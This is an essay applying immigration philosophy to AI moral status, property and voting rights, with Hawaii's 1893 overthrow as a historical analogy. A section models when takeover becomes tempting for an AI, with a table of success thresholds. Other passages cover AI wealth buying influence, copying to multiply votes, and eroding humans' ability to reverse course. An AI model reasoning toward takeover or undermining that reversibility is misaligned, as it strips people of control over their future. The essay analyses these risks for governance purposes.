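In a 1987 article, the political theorist Joseph Carens argued that borders should generally be open even if nativists were right about the facts. As Pomona College's *Open Borders* (2022) explains, he defends this on libertarian, Rawlsian and utilitarian grounds, so readers who accept any of these theories should take his argument seriously.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immigration* (2010) sets out two of Carens's arguments for open borders. The first is that citizenship of a rich country is like a feudal privilege, because people inherit it rather than earn it and owe much of their prosperity to it. The second is that closed borders restrict the freedom of citizens as well as migrants, for example by stopping an American farmer from hiring Mexican workers who want to come. Carens did allow limits if so many people would come that public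 order would break down.

David Miller replies that people have an interest in controlling how their country's public culture develops, even though economic forces may change it anyway. But having an interest in something does not give them a right to it. People also tend to exaggerate how distinctive their culture is and to underestimate how much it would change without immigration.

Christopher Wellman appeals instead to freedom of association. A woman may refuse to marry the man her father has chosen, and the members of a club may decide whom to admit. Wellman thinks the citizens of a legitimate state may likewise refuse newcomers. Critics answer that choosing a spouse matters far more to a person than choosing her fellow citizens. A state also uses force to keep people off its territory, which goes beyond declining to associate with them. On Wellman's account, weightier claims could in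 principle override the right to exclude.

Carens's comparison of citizenship to feudal privilege doesn't apply well to AI. It concerns people who are stuck somewhere worse through bad luck, and an AI in a data centre abroad is not obviously worse off for being there. His example of a farmer who wants to hire foreign workers is a stronger objection to restricting AI, because a customer who wants to hire an AI accountant loses some freedom if the law forbids it, whether or not the AI has any rights.

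Another of Miller's arguments applies better to AI than to people. He thinks borders help control population growth, because a country whose people could all move abroad would not have to deal with all the effects of its own growth. Similarly, a company that creates a million agents collects the revenue, while everyone else has to compete with those agents for jobs, land and electricity. Someone could object to this without being hostile to the agents.

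Admitting AIs as workers but not as citizens would raise a different problem. West Germany once brought in Turkish workers who lived there for years with almost no chance of becoming citizens. The philosopher Michael Walzer objected that this created a class of people who could be exploited because they had no political power to defend themselves. If AIs have moral status, Salib and Goldstein's plan to let them own property and make contracts but not vote would do something similar. But an immigrant who becomes a citizen gets only one vote, while an AI with the right to vote might multiply its votes by copying itself a million times before an election. A society that creates AIs with moral status may therefore have to choose between keeping a permanent underclass and letting anyone with enough computer chips add voters.

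Carens's later book makes that underclass harder to defend. Dumitru (2014) points out in *The Ethics of Immigration symposium* that only one of the book's twelve chapters is about open borders. Much of the rest concerns what states owe people who already live in them, and Carens argues that living in a society for long enough gives someone a claim to belong to it. If the bookkeeping agent has moral status, it would have a strong claim of this kind after forty years.

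### Refusing to create new members

A community can avoid this choice by not creating such AIs. A would-be immigrant turned back at the border loses something, but if a company decides not to build an AI, no AI exists to be worse off. Wellman's argument therefore supports a right to refuse more easily in this case, and Carens's feudal argument doesn't count against it.

Hanson draws nearly the opposite lesson from the fact that these AIs don't exist yet. He imagines someone who wants to stop people from leaving Earth, because space is so big that its inhabitants would eventually dominate and might kill everyone here. Hanson says each group may have reason to promote its own side once both exist, but that it makes no sense to be hostile to one kind of descendant before then. He thinks AIs will also be our descendants, because humans now pass on most of what matters through culture, and AIs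 will inherit things like law, music and friendship from us.

Even if Hanson is right that AIs would be descendants, it doesn't follow that we should create as many as we can. A couple who decide against a fifth child aren't hostile to the child. Hanson's space settlers, by contrast, already exist and want to leave, so a ban on leaving would trap them on Earth. A ban on building AIs would frustrate people who want to build or use them, but it would not trap any AI.

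The debate over whether states must admit babies as members helps show what changes once an AI exists. Brezger and Cassee (2016), in *Debate*, ask whether arguments like Wellman's would also let a state refuse membership to children born on its territory, since they are newcomers whom nobody has yet admitted. Carnes (2018), in *The Right to Exclude Immigrants Does Not Imply the Right to Exclude Newcomers by Birth*, answers that excluding a baby against its parents' wishes would wrong the parents, who are already members.

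An AI built inside a country is more like a newborn than an immigrant, and its developer is the nearest thing it has to a parent. But a company's wish to see its product become a citizen is much weaker than a mother's wish to keep her child. By Carnes's reasoning, a state could more easily justify refusing membership to a new AI than to a baby. However, he notes that defenders of closed borders generally make an exception for people who would otherwise have no state to protect them. An AI with moral status would be in that position wherever it was built.

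Carnes also discusses Michael Blake's argument that each new resident gives everyone else a duty to protect her rights, and that people may normally refuse such duties. Anyone who creates an AI with moral status imposes the same kind of duty on a whole society without asking. That is a good reason to let the society decide beforehand whether to create such an AI, but it does little to justify neglecting the AI afterwards, since the AI had no say in being created.

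Preventing someone's creation differs from excluding someone who already exists, but it can still be wrong. A law against births in an ethnic minority would not wrong the children who were never born, yet it would be monstrous because it would insult the minority's living members and control what they did with their bodies. A limit on building AIs does neither while no AI has moral status. If some AIs already had it, a ban on making more could insult them, especially if lawmakers justified it by calling AIs inferior. Limits are therefore easier to defend before such AIs exist.

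One country's restraint would not bind the others. Harari asked what a country would do if the United States recognised millions of AIs as legal persons and they began to run companies that wanted to operate in that country. If it refused them entry, it might have to cut itself off from American finance. It would also be excluding AIs that already existed, and if those AIs have moral status, excluding them is much harder to justify than not creating them.

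### Hawaii

Hawaii's history suggests that fears about foreigners are not always prejudice. In 1845 Hawaiians from several islands petitioned their king to dismiss his foreign officials and not to sell land to foreigners. The government refused, and an 1850 law let foreigners own land outright. Another law that year allowed commoners to claim the plots they farmed, but they ended up with less than 1% of the kingdom's land.

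Foreigners then bought land legally and planted sugar. After a treaty let Hawaiian sugar into the United States duty-free in 1876, exports grew about tenfold by 1890. Foreigners and their descendants came to own most of the private land and hold many government posts. Diseases from abroad had helped reduce the native population from probably several hundred thousand in 1778 to about 40,000, less than half of the people in the islands.

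Hawaii's politics stopped being lawful in July 1887, more than five years before the monarchy fell, when a secret league made up mostly of white businessmen and backed by an armed militia forced King Kalākaua to sign a new constitution. The old constitution had dubious origins too, since an earlier king had imposed it in 1864 after a convention failed to agree. The new one took away most of the king's power and gave the vote to American and European residents who were not citizens. It also denied the vote to Asians and set a property requirement that kept most Hawaiians from voting for the upper house. The men who took power were foreigners or the children of foreigners, and they used hostility to other immigrants to help them keep it.

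In January 1893 Queen Liliʻuokalani tried to restore the monarchy's powers. A committee that included some of the same men overthrew her, after the American minister landed about 160 marines and sailors. The United States annexed Hawaii in 1898, although more than 21,000 people had signed a petition against it.

Optimists can point out that a militia and a foreign navy removed the queen, not land purchases. Imposing the 1887 constitution and overthrowing the queen would both count as takeover if AIs did them. Pessimists can answer that lawful purchases gave the planters the means and a motive to seize power. Both points seem right. A ban on land sales in 1850 might not have saved the kingdom, since the United States also wanted Pearl Harbor, but it would have left the planters weaker.

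The size of an immigrant group was a poor guide to the danger it posed. In 1890 Hawaii had only about 2,000 residents from the United States. Chinese and Japanese residents, most of whom had come as plantation labourers, were more than ten times as numerous but did not overthrow the government. The planters' advantages were land, organisation and allies with warships.

The overthrow of the Hawaiian monarchy is also a reason not to rely on newcomers coming to resemble natives. Lorrin Thurston, who led the plot, and Sanford Dole, who headed the new government, were both born in Hawaii to missionary families, and Thurston spoke fluent Hawaiian. Most of the evidence that immigrants' children come to resemble natives is about families who arrived with little and had to fit in to get ahead. The planters in Hawaii did not have to fit in, and rich AIs might not have to either.

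The petitioners of 1845 only had to ask what American buyers could do once they owned the land, and whether the kingdom could still stop them. They didn't need to believe that Americans were wicked. Asking the same questions about AIs isn't nativism. The charge is still fair against people who assume that all AIs share one purpose, or who would take property from a law-abiding AI with moral status merely because it isn't human. It has little force against limits on how quickly people create AIs or how much land any one owner may buy, especially if the land limit also applies to humans.

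## Whether humans could still change course

Under one proposal, coexistence with rich AIs becomes disempowerment once humans, acting together, can no longer undo or redirect the arrangement without unbearable losses. Their continuing ability to do so is called reversibility. The Hawaiians who petitioned their king in 1845 had a similar concern. They wanted him to keep land out of foreign hands while he still could.

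A country could pass this test even if AIs owned most of its capital, provided its citizens could still tax them, limit what they bought and replace the ones that ran the ministries. If only AIs knew how to run the waterworks, a country could fail even though they owned very little. The test is whether humans could change the arrangement as a whole, whereas Ana's right to appeal against her AI landlord only protects her within it.

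### Permanent loss of potential

The idea comes from philosophers who study threats to humanity's entire future. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes outcomes that leave their victims either dead or "irreversibly crippled". For a single person, one example is a life sentence in prison, even if served in good health and with plenty to eat. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines a risk as existential if it could cause intelligent life from Earth to die out too early or permanently lose most of its potential for a good future. The second part includes very advanced futures that realise little of their potential value and that nobody can feasibly put right. Bostrom's example is a wealthy world run by machines that feel nothing.

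In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) describes losing humanity's potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. Civilisation could survive, for example, but in a terrible form from which it could never recover. This could begin without a visible disaster. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's comparison with parents who choose not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at first, but the choice may determine the rest of her life.

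*Gradual Disempowerment* applies the idea to human influence over the economy, culture and the state. It warns that losing this influence could be "effectively irreversible", partly because the process may damage the means by which societies normally correct their mistakes.

The word "effectively" matters because hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that even after human extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle bring everyone back. Greaves also imagines a global dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. If a free future is worth 100 and the dictatorship 1, the expected value of the future falls from 100 to about 2 when the dictator takes over. Greaves concludes that the takeover is an existential catastrophe despite the small chance of escape. By the same reasoning, a remote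 chance of regaining control of their future would not mean that humans still had it.

However, Bostrom's and Ord's definitions both extend beyond humans. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and according to *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord would include any new kinds of moral agents that we create. If AIs turned out to be wise, conscious and happy, handing the future to them might fulfil humanity's potential under both definitions. Barnett could therefore accept both and still deny that a lawful AI majority would be a catastrophe.

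The claim that humans in particular should keep the power to reverse course needs a further argument, and Bostrom provides part of one. He argues that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, so it is worth preserving our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. Even if a perfectly reliable genie granted humanity any future it asked for, he says, we would still risk choosing a terrible one that looked ideal at the time. This is a good reason to postpone an irreversible handover until people understand AI minds much better, but it does not show that they should never make one.

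### What changing course would take

Suppose AI-run companies have lawfully bought 60% of a country's farmland, and also run its power grid and distribute its food. Most citizens now want to cap that share of farmland at 30%. To succeed, they need legal authority, knowledge, means of enforcement and enough agreement among themselves, and the consequences must be bearable.

Parliament could normally pass a cap on AI property, but an earlier government may have signed away the authority to do so. Italy, for example, left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2016, but the treaty protects investments made before then for another twenty years. A similar treaty on AI property could bind a country long after its voters had changed their minds. The country could break the treaty, but other countries might then retaliate.

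Citizens also have to know what is happening. If AIs hold land through chains of companies, officials may believe that AIs own only 20% of it and see no need for a cap. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex legislation has become, how much popular culture humans still make, and how much elections and other democratic procedures still influence outcomes. Companies could distort such measures. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent money for decades to influence policy and public attitudes. A government would be especially easy to mislead if it relied on the landowners' own AIs to count their land.

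Once parliament has passed the cap, someone has to transfer the titles and, if necessary, remove the machines from the fields. If AIs run the land registry, the banks and the police, the law will work only if those AIs obey it. Law-abiding AIs would, but citizens would then be relying on the AIs' character. In the past, people whom the law failed could also protest in the streets. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that AI-powered security forces might predict unrest and stop it before it put real pressure on the government.

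Agreement may be the hardest part. Chin and colleagues count a group's inability to come together and choose goals as a way of losing control, even if nobody has taken anything from its members. In this example, the companies' shareholders would lose money from the cap. Investment might also move to countries without one, so the citizens may need other governments to join them. If ten governments must all agree, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that they all will is 0.9^10, or about 35%. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that if only some countries forgo the benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence.

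Humans shouldn't count as able to change course merely because they could do so if everyone cooperated perfectly. Greaves rejects, for a similar reason, a definition of humanity's potential as what we could expect if humanity followed the best possible policy. Many of the futures people fear, such as a permanent dictatorship, are bad because nobody expects humanity to follow such a policy in them.

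### Why an off switch may not be enough

The citizens might also have a switch that reliably turns off every AI in the country. They could use it to enforce their decision, but doing so would also stop the grid and the food deliveries.

Suppose shops and warehouses hold ten days of food, and people would need ninety days to learn to run deliveries and the grid themselves. Switching off the AIs that do this work would leave the country without reliable supplies for eighty days. Voters would understandably refuse to do that over a dispute about farmland, even if the AIs did not resist or threaten anyone.

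A much smaller failure has already shown how disruptive it can be when software stops working. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. Engineers could repair the machines because they still understood them and had other computers to work with.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that an off switch can be a practical safeguard when a model runs on known machines and nothing essential depends on it. Otherwise, they argue, stopping one system may not stop the process it belongs to, because other copies may still be running and people may already have acted on its instructions. Someone also has to notice the danger in time, although a warning sign can trigger automatic limits before anyone understands the cause. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask whether people can withdraw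 from an arrangement in practice, not just whether they have a nominal right to.

The country could make its switch more useful by keeping human crews who could take over within a week. A second AI system might do the same job more cheaply, but if it were a copy of the first, both might fail for the same reason. Either kind of reserve costs money even when nobody needs it, so a food distributor without one can undercut competitors that have one. Competition would therefore tend to make the switch unusable unless the law required every distributor to keep a reserve and inspectors regularly tested those reserves.

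Changing course is also easier when a society can do it gradually. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to give up nuclear power. It closed eight reactors that year but didn't shut the last three until 2023, which gave it time to build other sources of electricity. Closing them all at once would have been much harder. A society that can leave an arrangement over twelve years still has some control over it, as long as the problem doesn't have to be solved sooner.

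### Good changes that nobody should reverse

One objection to the reversibility test is that some changes should be permanent. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802, and people in Guadeloupe who had been free for eight years became slaves again. They would have been much better off if abolition had been irreversible.

But a people can make its own decisions hard to reverse without losing control of its future. Americans would need an overwhelming majority to repeal the constitutional amendment that bans slavery, because earlier Americans chose to make amendments difficult. Americans today could still repeal it if nearly all of them agreed, and nobody outside the country is stopping them.

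The example of slavery is also uncomfortable for pessimists, because abolition permanently and rightly disempowered slave owners. If AIs have moral status, a human power to cancel all their rights might resemble a slave owner's power, and ending it might also be right. So even if reversibility correctly identifies when humans have lost control, it may not show that they have been wronged.

### Whether humanity ever had control

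Another objection, a version of which Chin and colleagues cite, is that humanity has never controlled its own course, so it has little control to lose to AIs. Even in a democracy, a majority that wanted to close a particular data centre might not succeed, because courts and property law protect the owner. Nearly every country signed a treaty in 1992 to prevent dangerous climate change, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half.

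Humans have sometimes solved global problems together. In 1987, countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the agreement, and use of those chemicals has fallen by about 99%. Humanity also eradicated smallpox. Both tasks were much easier than controlling AI would be, since substitutes for the chemicals were available and few people wanted to keep smallpox.

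People have also had a weaker kind of control that requires no plan, because economies and governments have needed their work. This control has stopped very few injustices, but it has limited how far any system could go beyond what people would tolerate. AIs that could do all the work would remove it.

The objection shows that humans have less to lose today, but Ord's comparison with the uneducated child suggests that the future loss may matter more. A ten-year-old has never run her own life, but a decision that would prevent her from ever doing so still takes a great deal from her. Humanity might likewise become much better at governing itself, perhaps with help from AI, if it kept the chance to learn.

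### Powers that nobody would use

A power may also be worth little if nobody would ever use it. King Charles III can legally reject laws, but this hardly gives him control over Parliament, because British monarchs no longer use that power. People who had lived comfortably under AI management for two generations might similarly keep the right to end it but never seriously consider doing so.

If people have the power to change course but would not use it, its value depends on why. If they are satisfied but would act if their situation got worse, the power still protects them. It may also influence AIs without being used, since AIs that expect voters to react to high rents have a reason to keep rents low. People can also revive old powers. In 1975 Australia's governor-general dismissed the elected prime minister, using a power that many Australians had thought obsolete. The dismissal took effect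 because Parliament's officials, the civil service and the armed forces accepted it.

The power to change course is worth very little if people would not use it because they could no longer feed themselves without AIs, or if they could not recognise a reason to use it. Convergence Analysis quotes one of Ord's examples of futures that people might mistakenly choose, in which we deliberately replace ourselves with machines incapable of feeling, without realising how much less valuable they are. Voters in the last human generation could have full legal authority to stop the replacement and see no reason to.

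### If humans can cancel AI property

Keeping AI rights reversible conflicts with the case for granting them. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to expect more from trade than from war, and Assadi wants them to have property they would be afraid to lose. Both plans depend on AIs trusting that their rights will last, so AIs have less reason to keep the peace if humans can take their property away whenever they like. But humans would give up much of their power to change course by making those rights permanent.

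Carlsmith's comparison between takeover and lawful life shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose, as before, that an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at −50. A lawful life is worth 90 to it if humans leave its property alone and nothing if they cancel it. With a probability *c* of cancellation, takeover becomes tempting once its chance of success exceeds

(90(1 − *c*) + 50)/150.

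The last column of the table instead assumes that humans compensate an AI when they cancel its property, so that the AI keeps 80% of the value of its lawful life.

| Chance that humans cancel | Takeover tempting above: no compensation | Takeover tempting above: 80% compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 93% |
| 10% | 87% | 92% |
| 50% | 63% | 87% |
| 100% | 33% | 81% |

The calculation leaves out how human power affects the AI's chance of success. The army and courts that would let humans cancel AI property would also make takeover harder. If humans were strong enough to keep the chance of a successful takeover below 33%, even an AI certain to lose everything would have no reason to revolt. The conflict is most serious when humans are too weak to deter a revolt but still strong enough to threaten AI property.

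Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, was in roughly this position in 1802. Napoleon had sent an army there, and several of the colony's leading Black generals had joined the French. When they learned that France was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe, they turned against the French and won. Haiti declared independence in 1804. France lost the colony largely because people there saw that France might take back their freedom at any time.

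Property rights can feel secure even if they can be revoked. Assadi notes on AXRP that Alaskans still buy houses, even though the other 49 states could lawfully take those houses. But Alaskans also have votes, two senators and relatives in other states. AIs without these protections would need others for their property to feel secure.

### Ways to soften the conflict

The law could require a supermajority to cancel AI property. Suppose public support for cancelling it is equally likely to be anywhere between 20% and 70% at each election. A simple majority would favour it at 40% of elections, but a two-thirds majority at only about 7%. Over ten elections, the two-thirds requirement would reduce the chance that humans cancel AI property at least once from over 99% to about 50%. This would reassure AIs considerably, but not completely.

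However, a supermajority requirement also protects AIs when humans have good reason to restrict them. Thirteen states can block an amendment to the US constitution, and the thirteen smallest have less than 5% of the population. An AI that was popular in those states, or owned most of their newspapers, could keep its rights even if nearly everyone else wanted to remove them. Supermajority requirements would therefore suit the basic right to own property better than details such as how much farmland an AI may hold, which humans may need to change often.

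In the table, compensation works better than moderately reducing the chance of cancellation. Even an AI that is certain to lose its property, but will receive 80% of what its lawful life was worth, needs an 81% chance of success to be tempted. Compensation also makes humans consider the cost before they act. Germany agreed in 2021 to pay about €2.4 billion to the companies whose nuclear plants it was closing.

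Full compensation could return farmland to humans, but it could not reduce the AIs' share of total wealth, because owners who are fully compensated are no poorer. Reducing that share would require taxes or partial compensation. Full compensation also makes little sense if humans abolish AI property rights, since an AI that cannot own property could not own the payment. Humans would have to offer something else, such as a guaranteed supply of computing time, and AIs might not trust a promise from people who had just cancelled their rights. Britain's abolition of slavery also raises the question of who deserves compensation. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved.

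Rights could instead last for a fixed term, as patents do. AI property rights would then lapse unless legislators renewed them, so people would not need to take anything away. But AIs might worry as the end of the term approached. Britain leased most of Hong Kong's land area from China for 99 years in 1898, and by the late 1970s investors were already worrying about land leases that would have to run past 1997. Peace in Salib and Goldstein's model also requires that neither side can foresee a last round. Legislators could help by extending AI rights by a year every year, so that AIs would always have, say, twenty years' notice before losing them.

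How much this reassures an AI depends on its patience. If it discounts the future at 10% a year, twenty years of steady income are worth 85% as much to it as the same income forever. At 1% a year, they are worth only 18%. Pessimists worry most about patient agents with large long-term projects, and those agents would find a twenty-year guarantee least reassuring. It might not reassure humans either, because at 40% annual growth the bookkeeping firm would become more than 800 times larger during the notice period.

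Granting rights in stages avoids some of these problems. An AI might first be allowed to earn wages and spend them, then to own shares, and only much later to buy land. Assadi would give property rights only to AIs whose goals stay fairly consistent across situations, which excludes models like Claude Opus 4.5. Mistakes at an early stage would be easy to correct, because AIs would own little and few people would depend on them. But good behaviour with a small income is weak evidence of how an AI would behave with a fortune. Stages also only postpone the conflict, since humans would eventually have to decide whether the last stage could be reversed.

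The early stages would at least let humans test whether they can take back a right they have given AIs. A government could let a group of AIs own shares for five years, then require them to sell at the market price and wait a year before buying any more. If it announced this beforehand, the AIs would have no reason to regard it as a betrayal. The government would learn whether it could find all the shares, whether the AIs complied, and what stopped working during the year-long wait.

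## Where a line could be drawn between fair competition and disempowerment

If humans keep the power to limit AI wealth, they still have to decide when to use it. Competition law has dealt with a smaller version of this problem for over a century, because one firm sometimes wins nearly all the customers in a market without cheating.

In the United States, a firm may have a monopoly, but it may not get or keep one by shutting out competitors. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966, opinion on FindLaw), the Supreme Court held that a firm breaks the law if it has monopoly power and deliberately acquired or kept it by means other than a "superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Grinnell controlled three companies that provided 87% of the country's insurer-approved alarm services, in which staff at a central station watch for signals from customers' buildings. The companies had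 agreed to divide the business among themselves and had bought 30 others. The largest had also threatened firms considering competing with it, and cut prices where it had rivals while raising them where it had none. The Court upheld an order for Grinnell to give up all three. Under the Court's test, reaching 87% only by offering a better service would have been legal.

European Union law also permits dominance, but it requires more of a dominant firm. *Article 102 TFEU* (Lorenz, 2013) traces the idea that such a firm has a "special responsibility" not to hinder competition to a case about the tyre maker Michelin, which the EU's top court decided in 1983. Michelin gave Dutch dealers discounts that depended partly on how many tyres they sold. The court's adviser thought the variable part of the discount served mainly to tie dealers to Michelin, and that its effectiveness depended on market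 share (*Opinion of Mr Advocate General VerLoren van Themaat*, 1983). A small tyre maker could therefore offer the same discount and do little harm. A later judgment on vLex adds that a dominant firm has this responsibility whatever the causes of its dominance, so it applies even to a firm that became dominant by making better tyres.

In a case against Google, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) confirmed that EU law punishes only the abuse of dominance. Google had displayed its own price-comparison results prominently and pushed competing services' results down the page. According to the judgment on BAILII, a dominant firm may drive less efficient competitors out of a market by offering a better product, but it may not use other methods to exclude competitors that are just as efficient.

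The bookkeeping agent wins its clients by doing their accounts well, so neither rule would stop it from winning nearly all of them. But once it did, in the EU it would have to give up some tactics that smaller competitors could still use, such as discounts designed to stop clients from trying anyone else. A human running a dominant firm would have the same duty, so an AI that ignored it would not be gaining influence lawfully.

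### Persuasion that people cannot resist

Suppose an AI sells good pensions by talking to each customer. It never lies, but almost nobody can turn it down. Under the *Grinnell* test, this looks like business acumen, because the test is about excluding competitors, and a customer's inability to say no is not an offence under it.

The Google judgment comes a little closer to the problem, because the court accepted as relevant that people mostly look at the first three to five search results and tend to assume that the most visible ones are the most relevant, whether or not they are. Google's price-comparison service therefore owed some of its success to its users' habits. But Google had also treated competing services worse than its own, whereas an AI could be irresistible without doing anything to its competitors.

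Regulators could try to test whether an AI wins customers through merit or persuasion by having it sell a worse product. Suppose it persuades 90% of people to buy the best pension on the market, but only 40% to buy a mediocre one at the same price. Its customers are evidently responding to the product. If it can instead persuade 88% to buy the mediocre pension, their choices are almost no evidence that they are getting a good one. It would then be hard to argue that the AI had won on merit, even though it may not have deceived anyone.

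For now, a ban on false claims might prevent much of the unfair influence AI could have. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with chatbots in a 2025 study. The most persuasive models packed their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But a ban would do little to stop an AI that could talk people into anything using only true statements.

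### What competition law leaves out

Competition law protects competition, regardless of who the competitors are. If a hundred AI firms competed fiercely in every industry and no human firm survived, humans would have no complaint under either the American or the European rule. The human firms would be the less efficient competitors that the EU court expects to disappear.

Competition law also deals with one market at a time. The bookkeeping firm could own 21% of the country's capital by holding 21% of every industry, without a monopoly in any of them. Anyone drawing a line between fair competition and disempowerment would therefore also have to consider how AI wealth affects humans outside the market.

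### A ceiling on AI wealth

One simple line would be a ceiling on the share of wealth that AIs may own together. Suppose the ceiling is 30%. Once AIs reach it, each further dollar they earn raises the amount they may own by 30 cents, so they can keep 30 cents and the other 70 must go to humans. This works like a 70% tax on further AI earnings, which would give humans a large share of the growth and leave AIs some reason to produce it.

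A shared limit for all AIs would be hard to apply fairly, since a small AI might have to pay because a large one had grown. A separate limit for each AI would avoid this, but an AI could get around it by splitting itself into many owners.

A ceiling is also a poor measure of how well off humans are. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* points out that humans could still be rich if AIs got 99.99% of resources and humans got 0.01%. For 0.01% to be worth as much as all the wealth in the world today, total wealth would have to grow ten-thousandfold. If it doubled every year, that would take a little over 13 years.

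A more serious problem is that a ceiling measures ownership rather than control. The bookkeeping firm belongs to a foundation with human trustees, so all its capital would count as human wealth. AIs could manage everything in the country and stay far below the ceiling because they owned none of it.

### Property without politics

Another way to draw the line is to give AIs private-law rights, such as owning property and making contracts, but no political rights. AIs could then acquire any amount of wealth, but only humans would make the laws. *AI Rights for Human Safety* recommends giving AIs private-law rights and takes no firm position on political rights.

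AIs without votes might fear that humans would tax away everything they earned. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship already live with this risk. American courts enforce their contracts, and few governments tax them ruinously, because doing so would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. This is a fair point, but foreigners often have a home government that can object on their behalf, and most AIs would not have one.

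The harder problem for humans is that wealth can buy political influence even for an AI that cannot vote. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could let AIs keep their property only if they do not invest in such influence. Because a breach might do no visible harm at the time, they would base the penalty on how much closer it brought the AI to being ungovernable.

Such a ban would be hard to make complete. American law bars foreigners from giving money to candidates, but in 2021 the Federal Election Commission decided that the rule did not cover referendum campaigns. An AI could also pay for research that supports its views, or use its choice of where to build to push taxes down, as in the earlier story about the bookkeeping firm's foundation. A law that prevented all of this would have to control much of what AIs did with their property, which would make their private-law rights worth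 much less.

Salib and Goldstein also consider whether granting AIs rights too early might be irreversible. They expect that if humans ever needed to withdraw the rights, it would probably be because some AIs had done something very frightening, such as a failed attempt to seize power, and that humans would then unite against them. That may be true of violent AIs, but AIs that grew rich lawfully might never frighten people enough to unite them.

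### Votes for AIs

People in a democracy usually have to accept being outvoted. If AIs could vote too, humans who lost an election to them might have no more reason to complain than any other minority. On this view, AI influence is fair as long as everyone who lives under the laws has an equal say in them.

The ability to copy AIs makes this line very hard to keep. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. A small number of copies might be enough to change a result. In 2020 Joe Biden won the three closest states by about 43,000 votes in total, and without those states he would have tied with Donald Trump in the electoral college. Adding voters is also an old tactic.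 In 1911 the British House of Lords gave up its power to permanently block most laws after the government threatened to create hundreds of new peers who would outvote the existing ones.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to reduce the incentive to make them. A commenter under *ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, a discussion of elections among emulated human minds, doubts that restrictions on copying would work, because copies would be so useful that people would make them anyway. The commenter expects the result to be either a huge majority without votes or an illegal underworld that the government brutally represses.

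A country could instead make an AI and all its copies share one vote, but after ten years of different work the copies might disagree about how to use it. Or it could give AIs a fixed number of seats in parliament, so that copying gained them nothing. New Zealand did something similar when it created four Māori seats in 1867. Māori were numerous enough for about 15, but the number stayed at four until the 1990s. Fixed seats would protect humans from being outvoted by copies, but if AIs had moral status, the seats could be just as unfair to AIs as New Zealand's were to Māori.

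### A guaranteed minimum

A guaranteed minimum would let AIs own and decide as much as they liked, provided every human had enough land and income to live comfortably. This is far more generous than the Lockean proviso.

If AIs have moral status, they may have a claim to the same guarantee. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that AIs could be much cheaper to support than people. In their example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If a government had $400 trillion a year to share equally among eight billion humans, each would get $50,000. If a trillion AIs also qualified, everyone would get about $397. A human who needs $5,000 a year to survive would starve, while an AI that needs 1/120 as much, or about $42, would live very well. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think that any universal safety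 net would soon require limits on AI reproduction. Payments based on need would help, but the money would still run out if the number of AIs kept growing.

Land set aside for humans would be more secure than cash, because a farm can feed a family whatever happens to prices. However, it would be safe only as long as lawmakers kept it reserved. The United States reserved land by treaty for Native American nations, most of whose members could not vote. In 1887 Congress began dividing much of this land into private plots and selling the rest to settlers. Native American holdings fell from 138 million acres that year to 48 million in 1934.

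### A human veto over basic law

A human veto could protect such a guarantee. AIs might win every ordinary election, but a majority of humans would have to approve any change to the constitution, property rights or control of the armed forces.

A veto's main weakness is that it can only keep things as they are. If AIs had already bought 90% of the land under existing law, humans could not use their veto to get any of it back. Ordinary laws, which the veto would not cover, could also move a great deal of wealth and influence to AIs over time.

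People might sell their votes as well. In eighteenth-century Poland-Lithuania, a single member of parliament could block all its business, and foreign powers paid members to do so. Buying the votes of a majority of humanity would cost more, but very rich AIs could afford it. Paying four billion people $1,000 each would cost $4 trillion, or about 0.05% of what AIs own in year 40 of the earlier example. Bribery would be illegal, but an AI could lawfully promise everyone a dividend if the change went through.

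If AIs had moral status and greatly outnumbered humans, the veto would also give a small minority permanent control over everyone's basic law. Bostrom and Shulman, like Barnett, don't think moral status depends on what a mind is made of. But they accept that the law may sometimes treat two beings of equal status differently for strong practical reasons, such as how easily one of them can multiply. That could justify a human veto while uncontrolled copying remained a danger, but not necessarily afterwards.

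### Four test cases

The table applies these lines, along with non-domination and reversibility, to four invented cases. The ceiling on the AI share of wealth is 50%. In all four cases, the AIs obey the law, every human has a comfortable home and income, and humans have a veto over basic law. Only humans vote in the first three. In the last case, humans once voted to hand the government to AI trustees, who own nothing. The constitution does not allow anyone to remove the trustees or change this rule without their consent.

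| Line | AI fund owns 1% of national wealth | AIs own 70%, only humans vote | AIs own 70%, and campaigns they fund decide most elections | AI trustees govern well and cannot be removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition on merit | Fair | Fair | Fair | Does not apply |
| Ceiling on AI wealth | Fair | Crossed | Crossed | Fair |
| No political rights for AIs | Fair | Fair | Crossed | Crossed |
| An equal vote for everyone | Unfair if AIs deserve votes | Unfair if AIs deserve votes | Unfair if AIs deserve votes | Crossed |
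| Guaranteed human minimum | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Human veto | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
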